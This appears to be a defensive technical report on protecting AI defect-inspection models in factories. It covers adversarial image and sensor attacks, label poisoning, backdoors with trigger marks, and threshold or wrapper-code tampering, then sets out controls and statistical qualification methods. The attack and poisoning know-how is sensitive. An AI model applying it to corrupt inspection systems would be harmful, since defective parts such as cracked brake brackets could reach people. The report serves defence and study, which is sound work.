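The consumer goods maker Philips took part in tests of this kind with products from its factory in Drachten, in the Netherlands. *Towards Robustifying Image Classifiers against the Perils of Adversarial Attacks* (Anastasiou, Karagiorgou and colleagues, 2022) describes the line that prints logos on products. After each print, the printer triggers a camera inside a light box, and a model on an industrial server determines whether the product continues to assembly or goes to waste. Staff train new models on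 a separate server and copy them to the industrial server by hand.

The researchers used 3,564 logo pictures and 592 pictures of a decorative shaver part, about a third of which showed good parts. They added altered pictures to the training data, tried several other defences and built a second model to recognise tampered pictures. They describe combining the defences with this second model as promising.

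*Human in the AI loop via xAI and Active Learning for Visual* (Rožanec, Montini and colleagues, 2023) gives clearer figures for another Philips product, the upper part of a baby's soother. The unprotected classifiers were right about 93% to 98% of the time. Three of the four attacks cut this to below 30%, and the fourth cut it to 84%. Three simple image filters, one of them ordinary JPEG compression, restored accuracy to 98% against one of the strong attacks but failed against the other two. A plant that tested its filter only against the attack it countered would have wrongly thought itself safe. The researchers judged adversarial training the most robust defence, but their discussion gives no accuracy figure for it, so the degree of protection is unclear.

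Instead of changing the inspection model, a plant could also try to detect tampered pictures. *Machine Beats Machine* (Rožanec, Papamartzivanos and colleagues, 2022) tested this on 1,194 pictures of a Philips shaver part, some of them attacked. A method that grouped the pictures without being told which were attacked separated the two kinds perfectly, while two methods that were told did little better than chance. Methods that learn from labels should easily find groups this distinct, so the evaluation may have been faulty. The paper also reports that people could see the changes, so the result is little evidence of how well the method would detect faint attacks, for which a plant would most need it.

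Adversarial training alone has helped anomaly detectors only a little. Nafez and colleagues added it to six existing detectors, and none had an AUC above 26.7% on attacked MVTec AD images. Cao and Lin's team found that adversarial training made one detector worse under attack on BTAD, lowering its average from 11.7% to 4.9%.

PatchGuard, the detector that Nafez and Koochakian's team developed, makes up for the missing defects by creating artificial ones. The software takes a picture of a good product, finds a region that belongs to the product rather than the background, and distorts a small patch there. Training can then include attacked pictures of both good and "defective" products. A second step trains the model to use many parts of the picture at once, so that an attacker gains less by disturbing a few of them. This step raised the detector's AUC on attacked MVTec AD pictures from 60.7%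 to 71.1%.

Khan and Krawczyk's defence needs far less data and works with a detector that has only a few reference pictures of good parts. The defence shifts the incoming picture by a few pixels in several ways, scores each version and takes the median score for each region. The shifts help because the attacker fitted the pattern to the exact grid of squares the model uses. A small extra network then moves the numbers for disturbed squares back towards those for good parts.

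The table compares these defences on MVTec AD. The few-shot figures are for four reference pictures.

| Detector | Largest change per pixel value | Clean AUC | Attacked AUC | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFA, no defence | 2/255 | 99.2% | 0.2% | Cao and colleagues |
| AdvRAD | 2/255 | 93.9% | 81.1% | Cao and colleagues |
| GLASS, no defence | 8/255 | 99.9% | 6.7% | Nafez and colleagues |
| GLASS with adversarial training | 8/255 | 84.2% | 26.7% | Nafez and colleagues |
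| PatchGuard | 8/255 | 88.1% | 71.1% | Nafez and colleagues |
| Few-shot detector, no defence | 8/255 | 97.5% | 25.8% | Khan and Krawczyk |
| Few-shot detector with both defences | 8/255 | 97.7% | 76.2% | Khan and Krawczyk |
| The same, against an attack designed for the defences | 8/255 | 97.7% | 67.1% | Khan and Krawczyk |

The attacks differed in method and size, so small differences between rows mean little. Khan and Krawczyk also ran PatchGuard themselves and measured 92.7% on clean pictures and 68.3% on attacked ones, while its developers reported 88.1% and 71.1%. Their attack on the few-shot detector relied on the stand-in model, which may be why even the undefended version kept an AUC of 25.8%. A more direct attack might do more damage to the defended version too.

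None of these results would justify relying on the model alone. An AUC of 67.1% means that when a defective part is paired with a good one, the defective part gets the lower score about one time in three. Making a model more robust can also reduce its accuracy in normal use. By its developers' figures, PatchGuard scores the defective part lower in about 12 pairs in 100 even without an attack, compared with fewer than one in 100 for GLASS. A plant that is rarely or never attacked could therefore ship more defective parts after switching to a more robust model. The few-shot defence avoids this loss on MVTec AD, but it lowers the AUC on unaltered images by about two points on VisA and on MPDD, a set of metal parts.

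### Sensor readings from a weld

Some inspection models use heat, force or vibration readings, which are open to similar attacks. In infrared weld monitoring, for example, the sensor produces an image whose brightness represents temperature. Researchers have attacked two weld-monitoring models that use these images without knowing the models' internals.

One of the models checked 32-by-32-pixel videos of spot welds for expulsion, in which molten metal sprays out of the joint. When the researchers set one pixel near the middle to full brightness for 194 of the 5,283 frames, the model flagged every weld for expulsion, including the good ones. When they heavily dimmed the whole video, it flagged none, so every defective weld would have passed.

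Both errors probably have the same cause. The model seems to compare the brightness of a few pixels with a threshold, so a bright spot looks like an overheated weld. Someone who understands welding could guess this without white-box access. The same bright pixel worked on every video, whereas the attacks on product photographs needed a new calculation for each picture.

The other model graded images of a welded seam. Setting a single pixel to full brightness changed more than half of its verdicts on 150,000 images, and making the images about a fifth brighter changed nearly half. A faulty sensor with a pixel stuck at full brightness, or a technician who chooses the wrong exposure, can cause the same problems without an attacker. One pixel matters less in a larger image, but brightness would still matter. A plant could film a plate of known temperature at the start of each shift, which would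 reveal a dimmed image and probably a stuck pixel.

### Who would need such a faint change

Someone who can alter the camera feed often has an easier way to get a defective part passed than making faint changes to the image. Someone with access to the inspection server could change the threshold or replace "reject" with "pass". Someone with access only to the camera's network connection could send an old picture of a good part. None of these methods requires knowledge of the model. Faint changes are worth the trouble only where something blocks these simpler methods.

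| What the person can reach | Easier way to pass a defect | When a faint change would still be useful |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection server or sorting gate | Change the threshold or the verdict | Someone compares the stored scores with the verdicts |
| Camera or its network connection | Send an old picture of a good part | Pictures show a serial number, or software looks for repeats |
| Photographs that a supplier takes for the buyer | Photograph a different, good part | The buyer can match each picture to a part |
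| The part alone | Hide the defect on the part itself | Not possible, because the camera takes a new picture |

Line staff who can change the threshold don't need to make faint changes to images. The people more likely to make such changes are a maintenance contractor who services the cameras, a camera vendor or someone who has broken into its updates, and a supplier whose own photographs the buyer uses to decide whether to accept a batch. The contractor or vendor would also have to work quickly. On a line that inspects 600 brackets an hour, a new bracket arrives every six seconds, and the altered picture has to reach the model before it classifies the part.

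The plant should therefore close the simpler routes first, by restricting who can change thresholds and by storing scores and verdicts where no one person can edit both. It should then protect the camera feed. Some cameras can digitally sign each picture, so that software can detect any later change. Signing won't help if the attacker controls the camera, but a second camera with a separate connection would. The second camera can photograph a random sample of parts, and someone should look at any part whose pictures from the two cameras get very different scores from the same model.

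Staff should also check stored pictures for visible defects that received low scores, because they can't find a faint change by looking for odd patterns. Running the pictures through a different type of model may find some of these defects, although an attack on one model sometimes works on another. Testing with seeded defects could miss an attacker who recognises the test parts and doesn't alter their pictures.

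### Altering the part or the lighting

A supplier usually can't reach the buyer's camera feed but fully controls the part before delivery. The attack results above all come from altered image or video data, so they can't be applied directly to paint, polish or marks on a real surface. A physical pattern has to work from slightly different angles and distances, and under light that the supplier doesn't control. Changes of two steps in 255 would be very hard to reproduce on metal. Khan and Krawczyk leave physical changes to future work.

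However, a supplier doesn't need to keep changes that small. Filler or a coating can hide a surface pore from both the camera and a human inspector, so a more robust image model would not help. The buyer needs a check that doesn't depend on the surface, such as an X-ray image or a leak test. Cleaning parts before inspection would also remove some coatings and the oil and dust that cause accidental errors.

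Someone on the factory floor could instead change the lighting, such as by moving a lamp so that a scratch no longer casts a shadow. This takes no computing skill and looks like an accident. The light box on the Philips logo line is meant to keep pictures consistent, but an enclosure like it also makes tampering harder. At little cost, a factory could lock the enclosure, record when it is opened, and regularly photograph a fixed test card to compare its brightness and position with earlier pictures.

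### Ordinary changes in light and product

Ordinary changes in an image harm detection less than a white-box attack does, but they are much more common. The real changes in lighting, camera angle and background in *Beyond Academic Benchmarks* lowered detectors' AUC by at most 12 points, while the attacks usually lowered the AUC of unprotected detectors by more than 80.

An attacker can also choose the direction of the error and make defective parts look good, whereas a change of lighting usually makes an anomaly detector reject more good parts. But ordinary changes can make some models pass defects too. The spot-weld model looked for excess brightness, so a dirty lens might make it pass defects without any rise in rejects to alert staff. Each plant should dim and brighten pictures of known defects and record the scores to find out in which direction its own model fails.

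A detector can also seem ready for a new product variant well before it has much resistance to tampering. Anastasiou and colleagues report that Philips has to make smaller batches more often and wants to set up inspection for them more quickly. A few-shot detector suits this because it needs only a handful of reference pictures. On clean MVTec AD pictures, Khan and Krawczyk's defended detector had an AUC of 96.4% with one reference picture and 98.2% with eight. The extra pictures made a much larger difference under attack, where the AUC was 65.1% with one and 82.6% with eight.

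The choice of product also matters more than these high scores suggest. With four reference pictures and no defence, the same detector had a clean AUC of only 78.7% on MPDD, compared with 97.5% on MVTec AD. The researchers attribute such differences to more complicated scenes, varying backgrounds and parts that lie at different angles. Even without an attack, this gap of nearly 19 points is larger than the loss from real lighting changes, and larger than the loss on MVTec AD from switching from GLASS to PatchGuard. For a plant in this position, a plain background and fixtures that hold every part at the same angle would probably prevent more missed defects than any of the defences against faint changes.

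## Protecting the training data, the model and its settings

Corrupting the training data, the model file or the settings affects every later part until somebody notices, whereas altering a camera picture affects one part. In a 2026 test on steel, wrong labels damaged an inspection model far more than altered pictures did, so a plant with little time should protect its labels first. It also needs to protect the threshold and the code around the model, because tampering with either can change an inspection result even if the model is untouched.

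### Who can change what

| Step | Who has access | What they could change | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image collection | Line staff, camera contractor, a supplier who sends sample parts | Which parts go under the camera, the lighting, marks on the parts | The model never learns one type of defect, or links a mark with good parts |
| Labelling | Inspectors, an outside labelling firm | "Good" or "defective", and the defect's type, size and severity | The model learns that a defect is normal or minor |
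| Training | The plant's engineers, a vendor, the publisher of a free base model | The choice of pictures, the training program, the starting weights | A backdoor, or a weak model |
| Delivery | IT staff, the vendor, whoever runs the download server | The model file and its settings | The line runs a different model from the one the plant tested |
| Daily use | Process engineers, the vendor by remote access | The threshold, picture settings, surrounding code | The same part gets a different verdict |
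| Updates | Everyone above, and operators who overrule the model | New pictures and labels | Any of these, on a model the plant already trusts |

Updates deserve more attention as they become more frequent. *Data Collection for Training Quality-Control AI in Carpet Manufacturing* (2026) proposes a camera system for a carpet plant that uses each week's production to improve the dataset and, in turn, the models. Weekly updates make sense where defects are rare and specific to one plant's yarns and looms. But they also give a careless or dishonest labeller a chance to introduce errors every week rather than once a year, and leave less time to check each update.

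Some detectors change without retraining. *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (2026) describes a detector whose mistakes people correct by changing its stored examples of good parts. The software recalculates the pass threshold after each round of corrections. An operator who marks a reject as a false alarm on such a system is editing the model, so the plant should control the ability to make these corrections as carefully as it controls the training data.

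### Why wrong labels do more damage than altered pictures

Researchers at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) and VTT, a Finnish research centre, compared the two kinds of corruption in *Poisoning Object Detection Models for Surface Defect Inspection in Steel Manufacturing* (2026). They trained a popular object detection model, which locates and classifies each defect in a picture, on images from industrial steel manufacturing. They corrupted either the labels or the pictures to make the model misjudge how critical a defect was, get its size wrong or miss it.

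Corrupting the labels of less than 12% of the training data could lead to serious errors in size and criticality. Altered pictures had little effect on accuracy, even when they made up more than half of a class.

The 12% is a share of all the pictures and the 50% a share of one class. In a dataset with six equally large classes, half of one class is only about 8% of all the pictures. The two attacks may therefore have involved similar numbers of pictures, which makes the contrast less extreme than the percentages suggest, though the difference in effect is still large.

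The main finding concerns the size and criticality of defects, so it isn't evidence that the model failed to detect them entirely. A wrong measurement can still let a defective part through. If a customer accepts scratches up to 5 millimetres long, an 8-millimetre scratch that the model measures as 3 millimetres will pass.

Labels probably matter more because training adjusts the model until its answers match them. Suppose 100 training pictures show similar porosity and 30 of them are labelled "good". A model trained in the usual way will learn to give such a picture roughly a 30% chance of being good. If 60 are labelled "good", the model will usually call such a picture good. An attacker therefore needs to mislabel only a majority of the pictures that resemble the target defect, which could be about 1% of the data in a set of 10,000 pictures with 200 of porosity.

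A model still learns the right answer from an altered picture if the label is correct. Its training data also includes unaltered pictures of the same defect, and the camera on the line later takes unaltered pictures, so whatever the model learned about the alteration seldom affects its results. The exception is a backdoor, where the attacker makes sure the alteration appears again in pictures the model inspects after training.

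Anomaly detectors that train only on good parts have no defect labels to corrupt, but they treat every picture in the "good" folder as normal. Some detectors, like Khan and Krawczyk's, compare new pictures with stored patches of good ones. *TailedCore* (2025) explains that if defective parts get into the training set, the detector stores patches of their defects too, and then gives similar defects low anomaly scores.

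The usual way of choosing patches makes this worse. One such detector keeps only 1% of the patches, chosen to cover as wide a range of appearances as possible. A defect looks unusual, so its patches are more likely than average to end up in the store. *What Memory Composition Does Not Tell Us About Anomaly Detection* (2026) reports that bringing contamination close to zero improved detection in all 12 comparisons, although the cleanest store was not always the best.

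Automatic cleaning can also remove pictures of good parts that look unusual. *TailedCore* examines a method that discards the most unusual 15% of image patches and finds that it loses most of the patches from product types with only a few pictures. A plant that cleaned its data this way could start rejecting good parts of a rare variant. People should check what the software marks for removal.

### How much data an attacker needs

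Two other studies needed far more corruption than the steel study, and both help to explain what an attacker would have to control.

In federated learning, several factories train one shared model without exchanging their pictures. Each factory trains a copy on its own data, and a central server averages the results. In *PoiCGAN*, Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026) simulated this with 20 participants, 40% of them malicious, using public pictures of steel defects, power-line faults and material textures. From round 50 of 200, the malicious participants trained only on artificial pictures that looked like one class but carried the label of another.

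On average, the shared model misclassified 84% of the chosen class as the class the attacker wanted. Three defences designed for shared training reduced this to 67%. The attack lowered average accuracy on the main task by less than 9 points, while other attacks lowered it by more than 20.

Overall accuracy can hide this kind of damage, especially when there are many classes. If a model misclassifies 84% of one class out of six equally common ones, it loses about 14 points of accuracy. With 28 classes, it would lose only 3. A plant should record accuracy for each type of defect and check for sudden drops.

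The result has limits for a factory. The steel and power-line datasets contain different types of fault but no good parts, so the attack made the model mistake one fault for another and didn't show that defective parts would pass. Eight dishonest factories out of 20 is also a lot if they belong to separate companies, though it is more plausible if one contractor prepares the data at all eight or someone breaks into the software they share.

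*AutoDetect* (Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues, 2025) studied military vehicles rather than factory parts. The team at the Dutch research organisation TNO collected 1,456 pictures of cars, military trucks and tanks. They added a small patch to some training pictures and labelled the vehicles in them as military trucks, so that the patch would later make the model detect a truck. The table gives the best attack result on one of their two models, with its F1 score on unaltered pictures in the same run. F1 accounts for both missed and wrongly identified vehicles, and a perfect score is 100%.

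| Training pictures poisoned | Highest attack success | F1 on unaltered pictures |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 94.9% |
| 20% | 10.0% | 87.9% |
| 30% | 39.4% | 79.9% |
| 40% | 49.5% | 69.1% |

The other model reached 52.2% with 40% poisoned, and its F1 score fell from 94.2% to 71.5%. The models also mistook vehicles for trucks in pictures without a patch, at a rate similar to or higher than in pictures with one. Liezenga and colleagues therefore suspect that the wrong labels, rather than the patch, caused most of the errors. They point out that a manual check of the data, or a test on correctly labelled pictures, could reveal poisoning on this scale.

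The steel and military results suggest that wrong labels are the easier way to do general damage to a model, and that making it respond to a particular mark can be harder. The share of training data an attacker must alter depends on the model, the attacker's aim and how many pictures the plant has of the relevant defect, so no single percentage applies to every plant.

### Why accuracy tests miss a backdoor

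Some backdoors work much better than the military one. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) describes an early experiment in which researchers stamped a small patch on a modest share of training pictures and relabeled those pictures. The attack nearly always worked, and accuracy on ordinary pictures stayed the same.

An accuracy test on ordinary pictures seldom includes the trigger, such as the dot of blue paint on the pump housings. Even if five of 5,000 test pictures had a blue dot, accuracy could fall by at most 0.1 percentage points. More test pictures of the same kind would not help.

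Checking labels can fail too. Cheng, Xu and Yuan (2024), in *BadSAD*, planted a backdoor in an anomaly detector by adding small white squares to pictures of normal items only, so every label was correct. They also changed the training program, because the squares alone were not enough. The study used pictures of handwritten digits, clothing and everyday objects rather than factory parts, and assumed the attacker controlled the whole training process. Its findings therefore apply more to an outside firm that trains the model than to an employee who slips a few pictures into a folder.

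*SHM* (2026), from the French research institute CEA-List, provides evidence that a backdoor can also work on a physical object. In the institute's experiment, a neural network used signals from sensors on a metal plate to estimate a defect's location and size. The researchers corrupted the network's training so that it would misjudge a real defect when a certain object lay on the plate. The attack worked in over 80% of physical trials and over 90% of digital ones, and the network otherwise behaved normally.

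The team had presented only preliminary results and was preparing a full paper, so the figures need confirmation. The experiment also used signals from the metal rather than photographs. Still, an attacker who can leave an object on a structure doesn't need access to its computers at that moment. Clearing away loose objects before each measurement and taking a second measurement with an instrument that doesn't use the model would both be cheap precautions.

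Software can search training pictures for added marks. Liezenga's team built a tool that looks for regions unlike those in normal pictures. It separated marked from unmarked pictures with an AUC of 94% to 97% when the patches were 25 pixels wide in pictures 320 pixels wide. With 10-pixel patches, it did no better than chance on one large public dataset. The tool can help find obvious marks, but finding none doesn't prove that the data are free of tampering.

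### Changing the verdict without changing the model

The simplest target may be the pass threshold, which is often a single number in a file. *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* sets its detector's threshold at the score that 90% of pictures of good parts stay below. Someone could raise a threshold set this way without editing the number. Suppose a plant uses 100 separate pictures of good parts, and about ten score above the threshold. If someone adds ten pictures with very high scores, the threshold rises to about the highest score of any genuine good part. Defects that score just above the old threshold will then pass.

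Other settings matter as much. One file may set which part of the picture the model receives, and too tight a crop can cut off the edge where cracks start. Another may match the model's numbered outputs to the labels "good", "crack" and "scratch". Wrapper code, the ordinary program around the model, prepares the picture and sends the result to the sorting gate.

Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026), in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, tested what someone could do to 15 language and vision-language models by changing only the wrapper code and configuration files, not the weights. In the five main tests, their harmless changes, such as an added notice, appeared in 91% to 100% of outputs. The accuracy of the underlying answers changed by less than 2 points on six of seven standard tasks, so an accuracy test would have shown almost nothing.

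When only part of the software was signed, the attack still worked in 75% to 82% of outputs. The signature didn't cover the altered files, so some of the drop in the attack's success rate may come from how the test displayed and filtered the outputs. Signing the complete bundle, including wrapper and configuration files, blocks the attack because the altered files no longer match the signature. None of the 15 models was an inspection model, but the principle carries over easily to inspection systems, which also have ordinary code between the model's score and the gate.

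### Checking the pictures and labels

The first control is a provenance record for every picture, showing the part's serial number, the camera, the time, who labelled it and who later changed the label. If the plant stops trusting a labeller or a camera, it can then remove the affected pictures and retrain the model. It can also compare the labels with its reject records. A part that an inspector scrapped for porosity shouldn't appear in the "good" folder. For a purchased or downloaded model, the record should give the source and exact version.

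Two people should label each picture without seeing each other's answers, and a third should settle disagreements. *From Benchmark Performance to Tool Deployment* (2026) describes an earlier inspection process that relied almost entirely on individual visual judgement and had no consistent way to compare inspectors. The developers responded partly with a consensus audit of the pictures that were supposed to show normal parts. For *Real-Time Surgical Instrument Defect Detection via Non-Destructive Testing* (2025), two experts and a neutral reviewer assessed the labels together. Labelling separately first is safer against a dishonest labeller. If the plant can't do this for every picture, it should start with the critical defects.

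The third control is to relabel a random sample. The chance that a sample of n pictures contains at least one wrong label is:

chance = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Here p is the share of labels that are wrong. If p is 12%, a sample of 25 pictures has about a 96% chance of containing at least one wrong label. If p is 1%, the plant needs 299 pictures for a 95% chance, which is about 50 minutes' work if each check takes ten seconds. A checker who recognises only four out of five wrong labels would need 373 pictures for the same chance of catching one. Someone other than the labellers should draw the sample, and the checker shouldn't see the original labels.

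The chance that a random check finds altered labels depends on their share of the whole set being sampled. Suppose a set has 10,000 pictures, 500 of them of cracked parts, and someone relabels 60 of the cracked ones as good. That is 12% of the cracked parts but only 0.6% of the set, so a random sample of 25 pictures has only a 14% chance of including any of the 60. Comparing labels with reject records is worthwhile because it could find all of them.

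One disagreement proves little, because honest labels also contain mistakes. *Boxes2Pixels* (2026) notes that the boxes people draw around defects can leave out subtle damage, while labels derived by software can mark shadows and stains as defects. If two careful inspectors disagree on 3% of pictures, a sample of 25 will contain at least one disagreement about half the time. An attacker can take advantage of the fact that such mistakes are normal. *Untargeted Backdoor Attack against Object Detection* (2022) describes an attack that removes boxes from some pictures, and notes that people commonly forget a few boxes anyway.

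Counting disagreements and comparing the number with the plant's normal rate is more informative. At a normal rate of 3%, a sample of 300 labels should produce about nine disagreements, usually between three and 15. If someone had corrupted 12% of the labels, there would be more than 40. But corrupting 1% would raise the count only to about 12, which could easily be chance. In that case, the pattern of disagreements matters more than the number. Honest mistakes tend to involve borderline parts and several labellers. If one person marked obvious cracks as good in a single week, that needs an explanation, although the person may only have misunderstood the instructions.

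### Controlling what reaches the line

The fourth control is a locked reference set of pictures to test the model on, showing parts whose condition the quality department has confirmed by another method, such as X-ray or cutting them open. The people who train the model shouldn't have access to these pictures, because training on them, even by accident, would make the test meaningless. The set should contain enough examples of each serious defect to measure the model's performance on each one separately. The test would probably reveal label poisoning but not a backdoor.

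Fifth, the plant should sign the model together with its threshold, picture settings, class names and wrapper code. Signing software calculates a short code from these files, and the signer locks it with a private key. The inspection computer repeats the calculation and does not start if even one character has changed. At the Philips logo line, for example, staff copied new models to the industrial server by hand, and a signature would show whether the copy matched the approved version.

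A signature proves only that the files haven't changed since someone signed them, so a poisoned model can have a valid signature. Someone other than the person who trained the model should therefore sign it, and only after the tests. The signing key shouldn't be stored on the inspection computer, where an intruder could use it.

Plants sometimes need to adjust a threshold quickly, for example when a new batch of metal has a duller surface. They could let engineers move it within a narrow signed range and require a second person's approval beyond that. This would also stop the brake-part maker's vendor from loosening the threshold alone through remote access. The maker's score for who can influence the threshold would fall from 2 to 1, and the total for that wrong answer from 36 to 18.

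The last control before release is to run the old and new versions on the same reference pictures and compare the results picture by picture, because totals can mislead. If each version misses six of 300 defective parts, their totals match, but the new one may miss six cracks that the old one caught. Comparing scores can also reveal a problem early. If the new version still rejects cracked parts but scores them much closer to the threshold, the plant should find out why before it releases the update.

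This comparison can't reveal a backdoor that both versions share, such as one inherited from the same downloaded model. A model from a different source, trained on separately collected pictures, is less likely to have the same backdoor. The plant could run that model on a sample of production pictures and have someone examine the parts on which the two models disagree. The plant should also keep the previous signed version ready, so that staff can switch back to it within minutes instead of running a suspect model while they investigate.

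## Qualifying an inspection model and checking it in production

A signature shows that the line is running the model the plant approved, but that model may still miss too many defects. To qualify it, the plant has to measure both escapes (defective parts the model passes) and false rejects (good parts it rejects) at the production threshold. The plant also has to keep checking the model afterwards, because the lighting, parts and staff all change.

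### Why a sensible threshold looks too strict

Suppose the brake-part maker's system inspects 10,000 brackets, about a day's output, and 0.5% of them are cracked. The system rejects 98% of the cracked brackets and 2% of the good ones. It therefore rejects 49 of the 50 cracked brackets and passes one. It also rejects 199 of the 9,950 good brackets, so about 80% of the rejects are good.

The inspector who re-examines the rejects finds four good brackets for every cracked one, and the production manager sees the delay, but nobody sees a cracked bracket that passes inspection. Pressure to loosen the threshold can therefore build without any attacker. The table compares this setting with a looser one that catches 90% of cracked brackets and rejects 0.5% of good ones.

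| Per 10,000 brackets | Original threshold | Looser threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Good brackets rejected | 199 | 50 |
| Share of rejects that are good | 80% | 53% |
| Cracked brackets caught | 49 | 45 |
| Cracked brackets that escape | 1 | 5 |

The looser setting avoids 149 false rejects and adds four escapes, so it saves money only if an escape costs less than about 37 false rejects. A cracked brake part almost certainly costs far more than that. The standards organisation ASTM (2021) likewise treats a false reject as less critical than an error that lets a bad part into service. The plant should set the threshold from these costs before production starts, when there is no full reject bin to put pressure on the decision. Otherwise, an insider who wanted cracked brackets to pass might only have to persuade colleagues to loosen the threshold.

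False rejects make up an even larger share of rejected parts when defects are rarer or the inspection is weaker. The US Department of Defense handbook *Nondestructive Evaluation System Reliability Assessment* (MIL-HDBK-1823A, 2009) gives an example in which 0.3% of 10,000 parts are defective. The inspection catches 90% of the defective parts and rejects 10% of the good ones. It rejects 1,024 parts, of which only 27, less than 3%, are defective.

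In the same example, 99.97% of the parts that pass are good, but deciding by coin toss would still give 99.7%, because so few parts were defective to begin with. A plant therefore learns little about its inspection from the quality of the parts that pass. It has to put known defects through the system and count the misses.

### How detection depends on the size of the defect

A detection rate of 98% means little unless the plant knows which defects it covers, since a model may catch every long crack and miss most short ones. Engineers therefore measure the probability of detection (POD), the chance that an inspection finds a defect of a given type and size. They inspect parts with defects of known size, record each result as a hit or a miss, and fit a curve to the results. A common form of the curve is:

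ln(POD ÷ (1 − POD)) = b₀ + b₁ × size

If the fit gives b₀ = −4.39 and b₁ = 2.20, with crack length measured in millimetres, the system finds 10% of 1 mm cracks, 50% of 2 mm cracks, 90% of 3 mm cracks and almost 99% of 4 mm cracks.

Engineers use the term a90 for the defect size that the system detects 90% of the time, estimated here at 3 millimetres. The estimate comes from a limited number of test parts, and about half the time such an estimate is too small. Engineers therefore also calculate a larger value, a90/95, by a method that gives a figure above the true a90 in 95% of similar tests. If a90/95 is 3.6 millimetres and a 3.5-millimetre crack could break a bracket, the plant shouldn't approve the system, even though the estimated a90 is smaller than that crack.

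*Augmented Ultrasonic Data for Machine Learning* (2019) describes a90/95, a defect size, as the standard measure of inspection performance. The measure can sound more reassuring than it is, because a system may still miss up to one in ten defects of that size. The Department of Defense stresses that the purpose of the test is to find the largest crack the system can miss, not the smallest it can find.

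The department recommends at least 60 defects if the system gives only hits and misses, or 40 if it gives a signal that grows with the defect. A hit-or-miss estimate is considerably more precise with 120 results. The test should also include at least three times as many places without defects, so 60 cracks would need 180 crack-free places. One bracket can provide several of these places if the result at one doesn't affect the result at another.

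The most useful defects for testing an inspection system are those it sometimes misses. Very large cracks that it always finds give little information about where detection starts to fail, but test sets tend to contain too many of them because small cracks are hard to make. For ultrasonic tests, the handbook describes an experiment designed so that the system misses about a third of the targets. A vendor's demonstration with no misses may therefore only mean that the cracks were too easy to find.

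According to the handbook, a plant needs at least 100 chances for a false reject to show that the rate is below 1%, and at least 1,000 to show that it is below 0.1%. These are bare minimums, because if a system inspects 100 good parts without a false reject, the plant can be only about 63% confident that the true rate is below 1%.

The choice of curve also affects a90. The handbook mentions inspectors whose calculated a90 was more than an inch, although they had found all 12 flaws longer than about 0.15 inches. They had also reported many hits on tiny flaws, and a symmetrical curve could fit those hits only by lowering the estimated probability of detecting large ones. Plotting the raw hits and misses beside the curve would expose such a mistake.

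### When an average hides a weak spot

Detection also depends on the surface, the lighting, and the position and shape of the defect. If a system finds 99% of 3-millimetre cracks on shiny brackets and 81% on dull ones, it averages 90% on an equal mix, which describes neither kind. In a Department of Defense example, analysts combined results from four different disks into one curve with an a90/95 of 0.132 inches, but the curve matched none of the four.

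*Model-Assisted Probability of Detection Studies for Image-Based Human Inspection* (2026) discusses reporting a low point in the range of detection rates, instead of the average, for safety-critical work. For example, a plant could report the rate that the system exceeds in 95% of combinations of flaw and inspection conditions. This would show the weakness on dull brackets if the test included enough of them. An attacker who knew about the weakness would choose a dull bracket, so the low figure is also more useful for security.

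Most research on inspection models ranks them by AUC, the area under a curve that plots detection against false rejects. The handbook advises against using that curve for this kind of inspection. The curve doesn't account for how rare defects are or how detection changes with their size. A vendor's AUC of 99% can therefore help a plant choose models to test, but it isn't enough to qualify one.

These methods predate most AI inspection but remain in use. The Department of Defense revalidated the handbook in 2018, and ASTM's *Standard Practice for Probability of Detection Analysis for Hit/Miss Data* (2023) lists it as a reference.

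### What changes when the inspector is a trained model

ENIQ, a European network of inspection specialists, applies the same approach to trained models in *Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing Systems that Make Use of Machine Learning* (2021). Non-destructive testing examines parts without damaging them, for example by ultrasound. ENIQ wrote the guidance for nuclear power stations but says its principles also suit manufacturing. ENIQ's *European Methodology for Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing* (2026) lists the 2021 guidance in its table of recommended practices.

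ENIQ's main condition is that the model must be frozen, meaning it stops learning before the test and doesn't change afterwards. ASTM's guide on software that helps find defects in X-ray images likewise covers only systems with fixed code and settings. ASTM (2024) has begun extending the guide to other test methods. The American Society for Nondestructive Testing (ASNT) has revised its own AI standard and is taking public comments until 19 October 2026.

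The system proposed for the carpet plant would allow weekly retraining, which conflicts with freezing the model. ENIQ leaves continuous learning outside its guidance but outlines a compromise in which the qualified model inspects parts while a second model learns from the new data. The plant uses the second model's results only after that model has also qualified. The Department of Defense also requires a new test for any change to the settings used in a qualification test, so a new threshold needs its own test results even if the model is the same.

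Traditional qualification often has two trials, an open one to test the procedure and a blind one to test the person. For a trained model, ENIQ recommends a single blind trial with data that wasn't used to develop the model. This guards against overfitting, where a model performs well on the pictures its developers used but poorly on new defects. The trial should include especially difficult flaws, which for a trained model include types that were rare in the training data, even if a person would spot them easily. It can also include flaws smaller than the size the system must detect, to show how much margin it has.

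ENIQ's advice focuses on models that learn from labelled examples, so a plant that uses an anomaly detector has to adapt the advice. The plant can freeze the detector's stored pictures of good parts along with its weights and threshold. The plant should also treat every type of defect as rare in training, since the detector learned from none of them.

### How many defects a zero-miss test needs

A simpler test asks whether the system catches every defect in a sample. If its true detection rate is R, the chance that it catches all n defects is Rⁿ. For the result to be convincing, a system no better than the required rate should have only a small chance of passing. At 95% confidence, that chance must be at most 5%. In general:

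Rⁿ ≤ 1 − confidence

Taking logarithms and solving for n gives:

n = ln(1 − confidence) ÷ ln(R), rounded up

| Detection rate to show at 95% confidence | Defects to catch without a miss | Time for the brake line to produce that many cracked brackets |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | About 10 hours |
| 99% | 299 | About 100 hours, or six working days |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | About 1,000 hours, or three months |

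The last column assumes three cracked brackets an hour and another method that finds all of them, so the real times would be longer. A plant can't claim 99.9% detection from this test unless it collects 2,995 cracked brackets. It could make artificial cracks, but it would have to show that they look like real ones in the camera's images.

A system has to be much better than the required rate to be likely to pass. One that detects 98% of cracks has only a 56% chance of catching 29 in a row, which is the test for a 90% rate. A plant that can't accept so many failed tests can allow one miss in a larger sample, but it then needs 46 defects to show a 90% rate or 473 to show 99%.

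The plant must choose the sample size and the number of permitted misses before the test starts. A system that detects exactly 90% of defects has about a 5% chance of passing the 29-defect test. If the team can test up to three fresh samples and report only a pass, the chance rises to nearly 14%.

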